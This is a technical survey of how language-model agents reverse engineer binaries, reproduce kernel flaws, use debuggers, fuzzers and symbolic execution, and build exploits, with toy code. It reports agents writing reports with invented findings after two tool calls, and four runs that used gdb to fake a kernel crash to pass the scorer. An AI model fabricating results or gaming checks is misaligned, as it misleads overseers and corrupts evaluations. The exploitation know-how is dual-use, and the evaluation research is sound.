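Seventeen of the 90 attempts with the ordinary tool server scored zero. In 12 of them, the agent made no more than two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report anyway, with invented findings. For the toy password checker, this would mean listing the text stored in the file and then describing a network protocol that the program doesn't have. Only open-weight models failed this way. In the other five, the agent made more calls but still earned no points.

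The failing agents spent about a third of their calls fetching text from the binary, while the frontier models spent about a third of theirs decompiling functions. Among open-weight models, attempts with more tool calls tended to score higher, but among frontier models the number of calls made no clear difference. A scaffold could easily reject a report submitted after only two calls, but the extra calls would help only if the model learned something from them.

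The models hadn't run out of space, since no model's context window was more than 14.1% full on average at the end of an attempt. For Gemma 4, the prompt and the descriptions of the 61 tool functions already filled 7.2% of the window, or roughly 18,000 tokens, before the agent had read any code. The study didn't test whether a shorter list of tools would have helped the weaker models.

### How strong agents move through a program

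The three strongest agents read about as much of each program as the best people did, but in a very different order. The researchers recorded every function that an agent or a person opened, and compared these records with the program's call graph, a map of which functions call which. They counted a move as a jump if neither function calls the other and the two lie at different distances from the program's starting point. They also measured how often people and agents went back:

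$$\text{revisit rate} = \frac{\text{views of functions already seen}}{\text{all function views}}$$

Suppose an analyst of the toy checker opens `main`, `check_password`, `main`, `read_guess`, `main` and `check_password`, in that order. Three of the six views are repeats, so the revisit rate is 50%. An agent that opens each of the three functions once has a revisit rate of zero.

The table shows the median for each group. The people here are the ten best on each program who worked without a language model.

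| Measure | RPC, agents | RPC, people | Secrets, agents | Secrets, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Revisit rate | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
| Functions seen at least once | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

*Humans vs. Machines* calls the agents' strategy "greedy fetching". People follow calls from one function to the next, forget details and have to go back, so they rename functions and leave comments as they go. The highest-scoring agents never renamed anything, although the tool server let them. They probably didn't need notes because everything they had fetched was still in their context.

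How greedily agents fetch depends on the quality of the code they receive. When the tool server returned original source, the three strong agents opened 65% of RPC's functions on average instead of 89%, and 33% of Secrets' instead of 73%. Their scores barely changed. Readable names presumably let an agent skip functions that don't matter. On programs this small, a better decompiler would therefore mainly save these models calls and tokens.

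### Programs that don't fit

An agent can neither receive a whole program nor greedily fetch one if the code is larger than its context window. To find out how often that happens, the researchers decompiled 4,000 real binaries with IDA Pro and counted the tokens. They took 1,000 binaries each from Windows system files, Windows applications, Linux system files and Linux applications.

The decompiled code of 1.9% of the Linux system files and 39.1% of the Windows applications was too large for a context window of a million tokens. Disassembly took about twice as much space. Models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, such as Gemma 4, benefit most from receiving all the code at once, but two-thirds of the Windows applications were too large for them.

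These figures are optimistic because code that barely fits leaves no room for reasoning. The count also doesn't measure whether a model would understand a million tokens of decompiled code as well as it understood two small programs.

DeepBinary's largest target has 34,984 functions, so a million-token window would have room for fewer than 29 tokens per function. With a target that large, an agent has to fetch code selectively. The scaffold can also do some of the selecting. In Veritas, for example, the tracing step narrowed each case to about five functions before a model read any code.

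### Many narrow calls or one script

An agent that fetches code can do so in two ways. It can make narrow calls, each of which does one fixed thing, such as decompiling one function. Or it can write a script that runs inside the analysis program. Suppose an agent wants to find every function that unscrambles text the way the toy checker does. With invented function names, the script might be:

```python
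for f in program.functions():
    code = f.decompile()
    if "^ 2" in code:
        print(f.name)
```

In a program with 300 functions, narrow calls would put all 300 decompiled functions into the agent's context, unless the server offered a search for this. The script needs one call and returns a few names.

*UFC 666*, an October 2026 article by the French security company Synacktiv, makes the case for each approach by comparing two agents. Rikugan, which works with IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, makes narrow tool calls, while Frontkick, made for Binary Ninja, writes scripts. Narrow calls are safer because the agent can do only what the server offers. The server can also check the arguments before it runs anything, the logs are easy to read, and a person can approve risky steps. Scripts need a sandbox because they run arbitrary code, but they let the agent combine steps, filter results before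 they reach its context, and do things that the server's developers didn't foresee. If a script fails, the agent can use the error message to correct it.

These are arguments rather than measurements. *Agentic IDA with idalib*, documentation from Hex-Rays, which makes IDA Pro, describes both a tool server and a "code mode" for scripts but gives no figures for either.

Evidence from reverse engineering is limited. In *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, Lam (2026) had Claude models repeat one bug-finding task with several tool servers and several Skills. Skills are packaged instructions that teach an agent to use a program, and those from Hex-Rays cover writing scripts. On an 11-point scale, the tool servers averaged 90.0% and the Skills 81.8%, less than one point apart. The gap between the two Claude models was larger, with Opus averaging 91.8% and Sonnet 79.7%. One tool server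 scored nearly the same as the others with about half the tokens and time. These results all come from a single flaw, and Lam warns that other targets could give different results.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 14 models on 309 general tool-use tasks, none involving binaries. Scripts did at least as well as ordinary tool calls for 11 of the models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts, largely because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their longer scripts wouldn't run. In a separate test of tasks with several dependent steps, scripts had no advantage in short chains but led by 18.8 points in chains of 12 or more calls.

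That advantage may not carry over to reverse engineering. The functions in this test didn't return real results, and a model that wrote a script worked out the intermediate values from its own knowledge, so it could plan the whole chain in advance. An agent studying an unknown binary often has to read the current function before it can decide what to read next, so it can't script those steps beforehand.

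The success of a script also depends on how well the developers describe the functions it calls. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that describing the format of each function's result changed the success rate of scripts by up to 40 percentage points for some agents, and had no such effect for others. An agent that makes a narrow call can read whatever comes back, but a script has to process the result before the agent sees it. If `decompile()` in the example above returned a list of lines instead of one piece of text, the search for `^ 2` would find nothing and give no error.

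Scripts can still be worthwhile even if they only save money. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared the two approaches on ten general tool servers. According to the summary in *Beyond Plain MCP*, scripts saved tokens and time but gave attackers more openings. Those openings matter in malware analysis because the agent's input already comes from an attacker.

In practice an agent can use both. *Binary Ninja for Agents* (banteg, 2026) describes converting a 2004 Windows game to another programming language with Codex. A tool server for Binary Ninja worked for short questions, but Codex cut the middle out of long replies, including the decompiled code of the game's main loop. The developer replaced the server with a command-line tool that saves long output to a file and accepts Python scripts.

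In a 36-hour session, Codex issued 1,548 commands through the new tool. They included 547 requests to decompile a function, 246 for cross-references and 217 searches, but only 95 Python scripts, about 6% of the total. Codex used scripts for jobs that the fixed commands handled badly. For example, when a rename had no effect, it made the change in Python instead. This is one developer's account of one project, with no comparison run, so it can't show that the new tool improved results.

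Codex also renamed 67 items through the fixed commands and edited record layouts 48 times, whereas the best agents in *Humans vs. Machines* saved no names. The game project needed good names anyway, but the length of the work may also matter. An agent that finishes in 11 minutes can keep everything in its context, but over 36 hours the scaffold has to shorten the history of earlier steps. Names saved in Binary Ninja's database remain available after that.

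## Does a debugger change the result?

Human analysts rely on debuggers for memory errors, but taking one away from an agent hardly changed its results in one direct test. When Pu and colleagues removed gdb from K-Repro, their agent for triggering known flaws in the Linux kernel, its success rate stayed at 47% with one model and fell from 56% to 55% with another. In a test on ordinary Python programs, a debugger added 11 to 20 points for three of the stronger models, but it was their only way to check a value in the running program without editing the code. Both tests gave the agent source code, so neither shows how much a debugger helps with a stripped binary.

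### The kernel experiment

The K-Repro agent gets a security fix and the Linux kernel's source code, and has to write a small program that crashes the unpatched kernel. Pu and colleagues took 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a programme in which Google pays researchers for working attacks on Linux, so someone had already exploited every flaw in the set. Each run lasted up to ten hours, without internet access. A script counted a run as a success if the agent delivered a program and a report, and the kernel's log showed a crash.

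The researchers tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning level and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium level. With every tool available, GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the 100 flaws, averaging 19 minutes and $4 per case. GPT-5.1 Codex triggered 47, averaging 34 minutes and $4.70. Both did slightly worse on flaws that Linux developers fixed after the models' training data ended, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so memory of published attacks probably doesn't explain the results.

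The researchers then took away one thing at a time and ran all 100 cases again:

| Change | GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 56% |
| No gdb | 47% | 55% |
| No subsystem utilities | 50% | 46% |
| Simpler prompt | 46% | 50% |
| No commit messages | 36% | 39% |

For the gdb test, the researchers removed the debugging tools and every mention of them in the prompt, and told the agents not to install a debugger. They checked the logs and found that the agents had obeyed. A few agents tried the kernel's own tracing features instead, but these were switched off, so the agents did lose their view of the running kernel. Two identical runs of GPT-5.1 Codex Max with gdb scored 56% and 52%, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few points, though a benefit of 20 points would have been hard to miss.

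Subsystem utilities are command-line programs that configure one part of the kernel, such as its firewall. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had used them in 31 of its 56 successful crash programs. Without them, the agents read more source code and called the kernel's interfaces directly from C. Pu and colleagues found that neither change in success rate was statistically significant. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max's ten-point drop was larger than the gap between its two runs under identical conditions, so the utilities may have helped that model.

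The simpler prompt kept the technical instructions but left out the advice on method, such as studying the code before running anything and testing every assumption. This change made little difference to the scores.

Only the commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain their changes, clearly mattered. A sentence or two about what was wrong helped these agents far more than a live view of the kernel did. Of the 100 messages, 79 acknowledged a flaw that someone could trigger but didn't describe how to trigger it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 23 flaws only when it had the message and 6 only when it didn't. For GPT-5.1 Codex, the numbers were 18 and 7. In the 13 cases where the message didn't acknowledge such a flaw, removing it changed almost nothing.

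### What the agents used gdb for

GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the debugger for about 24 of its 130 tool calls per case, and GPT-5.1 Codex used it for 23 of 165. Both set breakpoints in about 60 of the 100 cases but almost never stepped through the code.

Pu and colleagues read the logs of ten successful cases in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max had used gdb. The agent mostly used it to check that its program reached the faulty code, or that its input had changed a certain value in the kernel. The output usually confirmed the agent's assumptions, and the agent rarely changed its program substantially afterwards. This explains why losing gdb made so little difference.

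Much of this checking was due to the prompt, which advised the agents to test their assumptions. With the simpler prompt, which lacked this advice, GPT-5.1 Codex Max set breakpoints in 21 cases instead of 62, and GPT-5.1 Codex in 9 instead of 60. The agents still had gdb, but they mostly used it when a case was going badly.

The four runs that used gdb to fake a crash exposed a gap in the scoring. The script relied on the principle that if an ordinary program with no special privileges crashes the kernel, the kernel has a flaw. This is sound unless the agent also controls a debugger, because gdb can cause a crash from outside. The researchers scored the four runs as failures and added a rule to the script to detect the trick in other runs.

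If this cheating had gone unnoticed, a model's score with gdb could have been up to four points too high. The debugger would have appeared to help, because the version without gdb couldn't cheat this way. Anyone who compares agents with and without a debugger therefore has to check how the crashes were produced.

### Did the debugger have anything left to show?

One objection to the result is that the log already contained much of what an analyst would use a debugger to find. Pu and colleagues had compiled the kernel with KASAN, a memory checker that reports an invalid memory access as soon as it happens. The agents could also read the source code.

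The toy password checker shows how much a memory checker reveals. Suppose again that someone types a guess of 200 characters and the program has space for only 16. The output below is shortened, and the second program is the same code compiled with AddressSanitizer, which does for ordinary programs what KASAN does for the kernel:

```
$ ./checker < long_guess.txt
Segmentation fault
$ ./checker_with_asan < long_guess.txt
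ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 201
    #1 in read_guess  checker.c:14
    #2 in main        checker.c:27
```

The ordinary program reports only a crash, which may come long after the copy that corrupted memory, so the analyst would open gdb and work backwards to find that copy. The memory checker reports the faulty line, the size of the write (200 characters plus the byte that ends the text) and the calling function, so few people would then start a debugger.

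The objection is weaker for runs that fail. If an agent can't trigger the flaw, the memory checker has nothing to report, and the source code doesn't show which values the kernel is holding at that moment, so only gdb could show the agents those values. In all 29 failed cases where GPT-5.1 Codex Max set breakpoints, the kernel reached at least one of them. For GPT-5.1 Codex, this happened in 18 of 22. In those cases, the agents could inspect the live kernel at a place they had chosen but still didn't find out how to crash it.

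Pu and colleagues conclude that success depends on understanding the cause of the flaw, and that gdb rarely helps an agent that has misunderstood it. An agent sets breakpoints where it expects trouble, so if it suspects the wrong object in memory, the breakpoints show that object's state. The researchers examined 13 cases that no version of the agent had solved, and in 8 the agent had misread the cause or understood only part of it. A debugger is also a poor tool for race conditions, which are flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost the same time. The agent has to produce the right timing, and stopping the kernel at a breakpoint doesn't help with that. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 29% of the race conditions and 64% of the other flaws.

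So the debugger could have given these agents more information, at least in the failed runs, but they made little use of it. The objection still limits how far the result applies, because the researchers didn't repeat the gdb test without KASAN or without the source code, the conditions in which a debugger could have added the most.

### A debugger for repairing Python programs

The clearest gain from a debugger comes from a different kind of task. *debug-gym* tested agents that repair faulty Python programs, with and without the Python debugger pdb. The main test used 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of problems in open-source projects. In a third version, the agent got the debugger only after it had edited the program five times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

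| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| o1-preview | 10.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| o3-mini | 8.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The gains for the first three models are many times larger than the variation between runs. GPT-4o did no better when it had a debugger from the start, but gained about four points when it got one later. It may have solved the easy tasks with its first few edits and needed the debugger only for the rest.

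However, the agents with pdb got more than a debugger. Without pdb, an agent could open files, run the tests and make up to ten edits, but it had no shell. To see a variable's value, it had to use one of those edits to add a line that printed it. With pdb, it could print any value or run a short piece of Python without editing the program, within a limit of 50 steps. An ordinary shell would have allowed much of the same. The prompt also differed, telling agents with pdb to gather enough information before editing anything.

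The scores without a debugger suggest that these other changes mattered. On a set of short programming exercises, o1-preview solved 90.5% and GPT-4o 76.4%, yet o1-preview did much worse than GPT-4o on the bug reports. In the logs, every model except Claude tended to edit repeatedly without opening more files. A model that uses its ten edits on guesses would benefit from almost any tool that made it look at the program first.

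The debugger had no clear effect on results in the short exercises. *debug-gym* also includes ten small faulty programs, chosen because people would want a debugger for them, and results on these were mixed. With the debugger, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek rose from 83% to 100%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 57% to 37%. o1-preview solved all ten with or without it.

K-Repro's agents were in a better position even without gdb, because they could write and run as many programs as they liked and read the kernel's messages after each one. The two results are therefore compatible. A debugger helps an agent with few other ways to observe a running program, and adds much less for one with several. All of the models in the Python test are long out of date, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much a debugger would help current agents.

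### Does the kernel result apply to stripped binaries?

A debugger should help more when an agent has only a stripped binary. The agent can't read the source code, and it usually can't recompile the program with a memory checker. Some values, like the letters of the toy password, may be easier to read from memory than to work out from decompiled code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of program in *CREBench*, but never without a debugger.

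Their 432 tasks are larger versions of the toy checker. Each program encrypts what the user types and compares the result with a stored value, and the agent has to find the input that the program accepts. The researchers wrote their own versions of 48 encryption methods and hid the key as a plain constant, in scattered pieces, or as the output of a simple calculation. They compiled each program at three levels of difficulty. The hardest level combined heavy compiler optimisation with scrambling of the number tables that reveal which encryption method is used. A tool that recognises such tables identified 20 of the 48 methods at the easier levels and only one at the hardest.

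The agent received the binary, Ghidra's decompiled code, a shell and a gdb tool. It could earn 25 points each for naming the encryption method, recovering the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the accepted input. It had 30 rounds, and the best of three attempts counted.

GPT-5.4 ranked first of eight models with 64 points out of 100, and it found the accepted input in 59% of the tasks. Three human experts scored 92. The real gap is probably wider than these averages suggest, because the experts worked only on 48 programs at the hardest level, where every model did worse than on easier levels. But the experts also had up to two hours per program and could look things up online. The scaffold also lowered GPT-5.4's score somewhat. On 48 of the hardest tasks, with one attempt each, the model scored 33 points in the researchers' own scaffold and 45 in Codex.

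Chen and colleagues conclude that dynamic analysis is a relative weakness of current models. Their evidence is a count of gdb calls in 9,605 attempts by all eight models, together with their own reading of the logs:

| gdb calls in the attempt | Share of attempts | Average score | Share with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 32.6 | 13.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20.6 | 3.5% |
| 2–4 | 29% | 19.0 | 2.8% |
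| 5–7 | 14% | 19.0 | 1.7% |
| 8 or more | 9% | 12.5 | 0.8% |

Agents that used gdb more did worse. Chen and colleagues interpret heavy use as a sign that an agent is already stuck, not as the cause of its failure. Successful agents opened gdb once or twice to check a specific value, while failing agents repeatedly set a breakpoint, disassembled some code and reran the program without getting closer to an answer.

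The pattern also has simpler explanations. An agent that recognises an easy encryption method can finish in a few rounds with little need for gdb, while an agent working on a hard task has time to call it many times. The table also mixes strong and weak models, which may differ in how often they debug.

K-Repro's logs contain a similar pattern. With the simpler prompt, GPT-5.1 Codex Max set breakpoints in 32% of its failed cases and 10% of its successful ones. But when Pu and colleagues removed gdb under the full prompt, the success rate didn't rise. Agents can use a debugger more often in failed cases even if the debugger doesn't cause the failures.

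The evidence that models are weak at dynamic analysis is therefore suggestive at best. The tasks do show that a debugger could have helped. A program must assemble its key in memory before it can encrypt anything, no matter how it hides the key, so an analyst who pauses it at the right moment can read the key. Chen and colleagues point this out, and add that the agent must first work out where to look. That takes some understanding of the decompiled code, which is also what K-Repro's failing agents lacked.

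It's still unknown whether K-Repro's result applies to stripped binaries, and other studies of binaries don't settle the question. The strongest agents in *Humans vs. Machines* matched the best people on two small programs without being able to run them, so a debugger isn't essential for understanding a small binary. DeepBinary's agents had WinDbg in all five tool conditions, so that experiment didn't test the debugger's effect.

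### From a crash to an exploit

K-Repro could stop as soon as the kernel crashed, but an attacker has to turn the flaw into a controlled effect, such as reading secret memory or running code. That often requires knowing what lies next to the corrupted memory and at which addresses. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this step, and they differ in the debugging tools they supply.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to run code that it shouldn't be able to run. The researchers supplied no tools made for finding or exploiting flaws, and noted that such tools might raise the scores. However, agents could install standard Linux and Python packages, which would include gdb. The target programs ran without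 a memory checker, because a checker would stop the attack at the first invalid memory access.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave their agents more tools. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the agents had gdb, its exploit-development add-on pwndbg, and versions of the engine compiled for debugging and with a memory checker. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, instead disabled the agents' shell and gave them a fixed set of tool calls for 45 tasks in the Linux and Windows kernels.

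| Benchmark by | Debugging tools supplied | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None, but agents could install packages | Models, time limits, the target's defences |
| Lee and Brumley | gdb with pwndbg, debugging and memory-checker builds | Models, coaching during the run, the agent software |
| Jang and colleagues | Linux: gdb scripts and a memory checker; Windows: WinDbg | Models, agent software, whether the agent got a working proof of concept |

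None of the three benchmarks varied the debugger, so their scores don't measure how much it contributes to an exploit. Comparing scores across the benchmarks wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the targets, time limits and definitions of success differ.

The Linux and Windows tests by Jang and colleagues also differ in more than the debugger. Without a proof of concept, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in their test, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. The Windows agents had no source code, a different debugger, a different kind of target effect and a larger budget of tool calls. The researchers warn against attributing the gap to any one of these differences.

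Their figures do show how much work remains after a crash. On Linux, Claude Opus 4.6 triggered a kernel fault or a memory-checker report in 21 of the 25 tasks but achieved the required effect in only 14. GPT-5.4 triggered a fault or report in 17 and achieved the effect in 5. K-Repro's gdb test covers only the work up to the crash.

In successful runs, Jang and colleagues saw agents use debuggers to get facts that a crash report doesn't contain. One Linux agent had leaked an address from the kernel and used gdb to look up how far that address was from the start of the kernel's code. A Windows agent used WinDbg to check that it had written the right value to the right place. These examples show that a debugger is useful for exploitation, but not that it is necessary. The distance the Linux agent looked up is fixed when the kernel is compiled, so an agent with a shell could have found it in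 the kernel's symbol table instead.

A good debugger also isn't enough on its own. Lee and Brumley tested nine models with the same version of gdb. In the plain scaffold, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code in V8 on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight public models did so on none. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it ran in Codex.

The scaffold can matter a good deal even with the same model and debugger. With a proof of concept to start from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Jang and colleagues gave both scaffolds the same prompt, tools and limit on calls. They suspect from the logs that the scaffolds differ in how well they help the model use feedback from a test run in its next attempt. On the Windows tasks, the scores were almost equal, at 5 and 6 out of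 20.

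## What do fuzzers and symbolic execution add?

A debugger shows an agent one run of a program at a time, while a fuzzer can try thousands of inputs per second without help from a model. For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest for automated bug-finding systems, the organisers planted 63 bugs. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of them, and the finalists, which combined fuzzers with language models, found 22 of the other 29. The models therefore helped a good deal, but the contest doesn't show how much the fuzzers contributed, because every finalist ran them. In a separate comparison on Linux kernel flaws, an agent without a fuzzer did better than a fuzzer alone.

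### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A fuzzer needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the function under test. For the toy password checker, it could be:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size >= 5 && check_password((const char *)data))
        abort();                 /* crash on the right password */
    return 0;
}
```

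A coverage-guided fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an input from its collection, the corpus, which starts with a few examples called seeds.
2. It changes the input at random, for instance by flipping a bit or replacing some bytes.
3. It runs the harness. The compiler has added counters to the code, so each run leaves a record of which branches the program took and how often.
4. If the record contains anything new, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the corpus. Otherwise it throws the input away.
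5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.

With "hello" as the seed, part of a session might go like this:

```
hello    loop stops at letter 1    kept (seed)
mello    loop stops at letter 2    kept
mxllo    loop stops at letter 2    discarded
mallo    loop stops at letter 3    kept
```

The method works only if a nearly right input takes a different path through the program from a wrong one. If the checker compared a hash of the whole guess instead of single letters, every wrong guess would take the same path, and the fuzzer would be guessing blindly. Checksums, encryption and compression have the same effect in real programs. Strict file formats are also an obstacle because the program rejects most random changes before they reach any interesting code. Testers can help by supplying a dictionary of words the format uses or a grammar that describes it.

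### A directed fuzzer compared with an agent

A directed fuzzer tries to reach one chosen part of a program, such as the lines that a security fix changed. It calculates how far each piece of code is from the target, then spends most of its time changing the inputs that came closest. If the target is the function that reads colour profiles in an image viewer, the fuzzer would make many variants of an image that reached the function's caller, and few of an image that the viewer rejected at once.

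When the target is the Linux kernel, an input is a sequence of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The fuzzer needs a description of each call and its arguments. Pu and colleagues call preparing these descriptions a bottleneck, because fuzzers do much worse without good ones.

The K-Repro paper compares K-Repro, an agent for triggering known kernel flaws, with SyzDirect, the best directed fuzzer for the same job. SyzDirect doesn't run on newer kernels, so the comparison uses the 100 older flaws from SyzDirect's own evaluation. The kernel could be rebuilt for only 85 of them. The K-Repro paper doesn't rerun SyzDirect but takes its results from the original SyzDirect paper, which covers all 100.

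| | K-Repro | SyzDirect |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws triggered | 57 of 85 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Average time per success | 17 minutes | 11.7 hours |
| Average time, including failures | 22 minutes | 18.9 hours |

The last figure for SyzDirect counts each failure as 24 hours. SyzDirect had ten runs per flaw and needed only one to succeed, which is a generous rule. K-Repro cost an average of $2.19 per flaw.

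The difference between the two sets of flaws can't explain K-Repro's higher success rate. Even if SyzDirect had failed on all 15 missing flaws, it would have triggered only 42 of the remaining 85, or 49%. These flaws also suit fuzzers, because they come from Syzbot, a system that finds kernel bugs by fuzzing. Of the 100 flaws in K-Repro's main test, only three are among those that Syzbot can find.

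K-Repro had other advantages, though. It could read the commit message, which had clearly helped it in the main test and which a fuzzer can't use. Syzbot also publishes programs that trigger the bugs it finds, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Pu and colleagues found no clear sign of memorisation in their main test, but that test used different flaws.

The comparison therefore shows that an agent can replace a directed fuzzer for many known flaws, at least when it has the fix and the source code. It doesn't show whether K-Repro would improve with a fuzzer. Pu and colleagues suggest trying this for race conditions, where K-Repro was weakest. A fuzzer can repeat an attempt until the timing happens to be right.

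### Solving for the password with angr

A symbolic-execution tool calculates an input that reaches a chosen place in a program. One such tool, angr, works on binaries and is scripted in Python. For the toy checker, the script needs three addresses from the disassembly: the start of the function, the code for "return 1" and the code for "return 0".

```python
import angr, claripy

project = angr.Project("./checker", auto_load_libs=False)
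guess = claripy.BVS("guess", 5 * 8)                # five unknown bytes
state = project.factory.call_state(0x401136, 0x500000)
state.memory.store(0x500000, guess)

search = project.factory.simulation_manager(state)
search.explore(find=0x401151, avoid=0x401157)
print(search.found[0].solver.eval(guess, cast_to=bytes))   # b'maple'
```

When angr first reaches the comparison, the first letter has no fixed value, so angr splits the run into two copies. In one copy, the letter is wrong and the program goes to "return 0", so angr abandons that copy, as the script specifies. In the other copy, the letter is right, and angr records that condition and continues. After five rounds, this copy reaches "return 1", and the solver computes the password from the recorded conditions.

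An agent has to understand the program a little before it can write this script. If it gave the wrong address for success, angr would search for an input that reaches the wrong part of the program.

Symbolic execution slows down on larger programs, partly because they have more branches. A loop whose length depends on the input can also add a copy of the program state on every iteration. The conditions the solver must satisfy get longer too. After a few rounds of encryption, each output bit depends on most of the input bits, and the solver may never finish.

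Concolic execution limits the number of copies by following one real run. With the guess "mango", the tool records that the first two letters were right and the third was wrong. It reverses the last condition, solves for an input that meets all three, and gets "mapgo". A fuzzer that has stopped making progress can give the tool an input and get back one that passes the check where it was stuck.

Functions outside the program also cause trouble. The system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, described in *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), used a concolic tool called SymCC, which came with descriptions of only 30 functions in the standard C library. When data passes through any other library function, SymCC treats the result as a fixed value and can no longer solve for it. The team had a language model draft the missing descriptions and added 13 before the contest. The drafts were often wrong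 and people had to correct them, so the team didn't let the system write new ones during the contest. SymCC also failed to compile 161 of 411 open-source projects until the team repaired it.

### What agents did with these tools on small programs

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gives agents programs much like the toy checker. The agent has to find a password or file that the binary accepts, or write a script that produces a valid serial number for any username. It works in a shell with angr, the solver Z3, gdb, Ghidra and two emulators, which imitate a processor so that the agent can run a single function in isolation. Each run lasts five minutes and allows three submissions.

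Twelve of the 20 tasks come from the researchers' own templates, with 17 to 54 lines of source code each. The other eight are public exercises, which are harder but may have published solutions. The table shows how many tasks each model solved:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 easier templates | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 harder templates | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 public exercises | 3 | 2 | 1 |

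David and Gervais logged the kinds of tools each agent used but don't report which ones the successful runs relied on. From the logs, they describe GPT-5.5 as quicker to turn the constants it found into a short script and submit the answer, while the other two models spent more time exploring. Thirteen of GPT-5.5's 14 successes took 12 commands or fewer. One task combines a running checksum with table lookups to make simple symbolic execution awkward. GPT-5.5 solved it in 69 seconds, and the other two models ran out of time.

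For code this short, an agent can often reverse the arithmetic itself, as a reader can with the toy checker, so a solver may not help much. The time limit also discourages slow tools, since a symbolic search that takes four minutes would leave almost no time to read the program first. All 29 successful runs succeeded on their first submission, and all 31 failed runs ended without submitting anything. Every model had the same tools throughout, so the scores can be used to compare models but not to measure what angr or Z3 contributed.

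### How the AI Cyber Challenge finalists combined fuzzers and models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help. They had the source code and, for every scored project, ready-made harnesses. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of all seven systems and the contest's records.

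In CrackMeBench, the agent can call a solver as one tool among many. The finalists mostly connected models and fuzzers in two other ways.

**The model prepares material for the fuzzer.** Six teams had models write seeds, and four also asked for inputs that would get past a branch where the fuzzer was stuck. The model usually wrote a Python script to generate the input, which makes it easier to get lengths and compressed data right. Kim and colleagues had a model write a separate dictionary for each function. To filter out invented words, they asked several times and kept only those that appeared in every answer. One of the teams also had models write harnesses for projects that lacked one, although the organisers didn't score those projects.

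**The fuzzers and the agents run in parallel and exchange results.** Five teams had agents try to write crashing inputs directly, and all five passed those inputs to the fuzzers, including the failed attempts, because an input that almost causes a crash makes a good seed. Three teams also used the fuzzers' results to guide the agents.

The teams differed greatly in how much they relied on models. The bug counts below include some bugs that the organisers hadn't planted:

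| Team | How its system looked for bugs | Bugs found | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several fuzzers, concolic execution and agents | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzers, with seeds from models | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Theori | Agents that pursue suspected bugs, plus fuzzers | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzers with seeds from models, plus an agent | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
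| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Ten model-based strategies, plus one basic fuzzer | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | Many fuzzing techniques and agents | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzers, with seeds from models | 1 | $600 | $7,100 |

42-b3yond-6ug came within two bugs of the winner while spending about 1/27 as much on models. But this result doesn't prove fuzzers matter more than agents, because several rivals had breakdowns. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the first half of the contest, and Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early.

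### Which bugs needed a model

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues measured what fuzzing alone could have found. For up to six hours, they ran many copies of a fuzzer on each harness that could reach a planted bug, and they repeated this three times.

| Language | Planted bugs | Fuzzing alone found | Only the finalists found | Nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

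Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 of the 22 bugs in the fourth column. Fuzzing did badly on Java partly because the programs expected more structured input, and partly because many of the bugs made the program hang or run out of memory.

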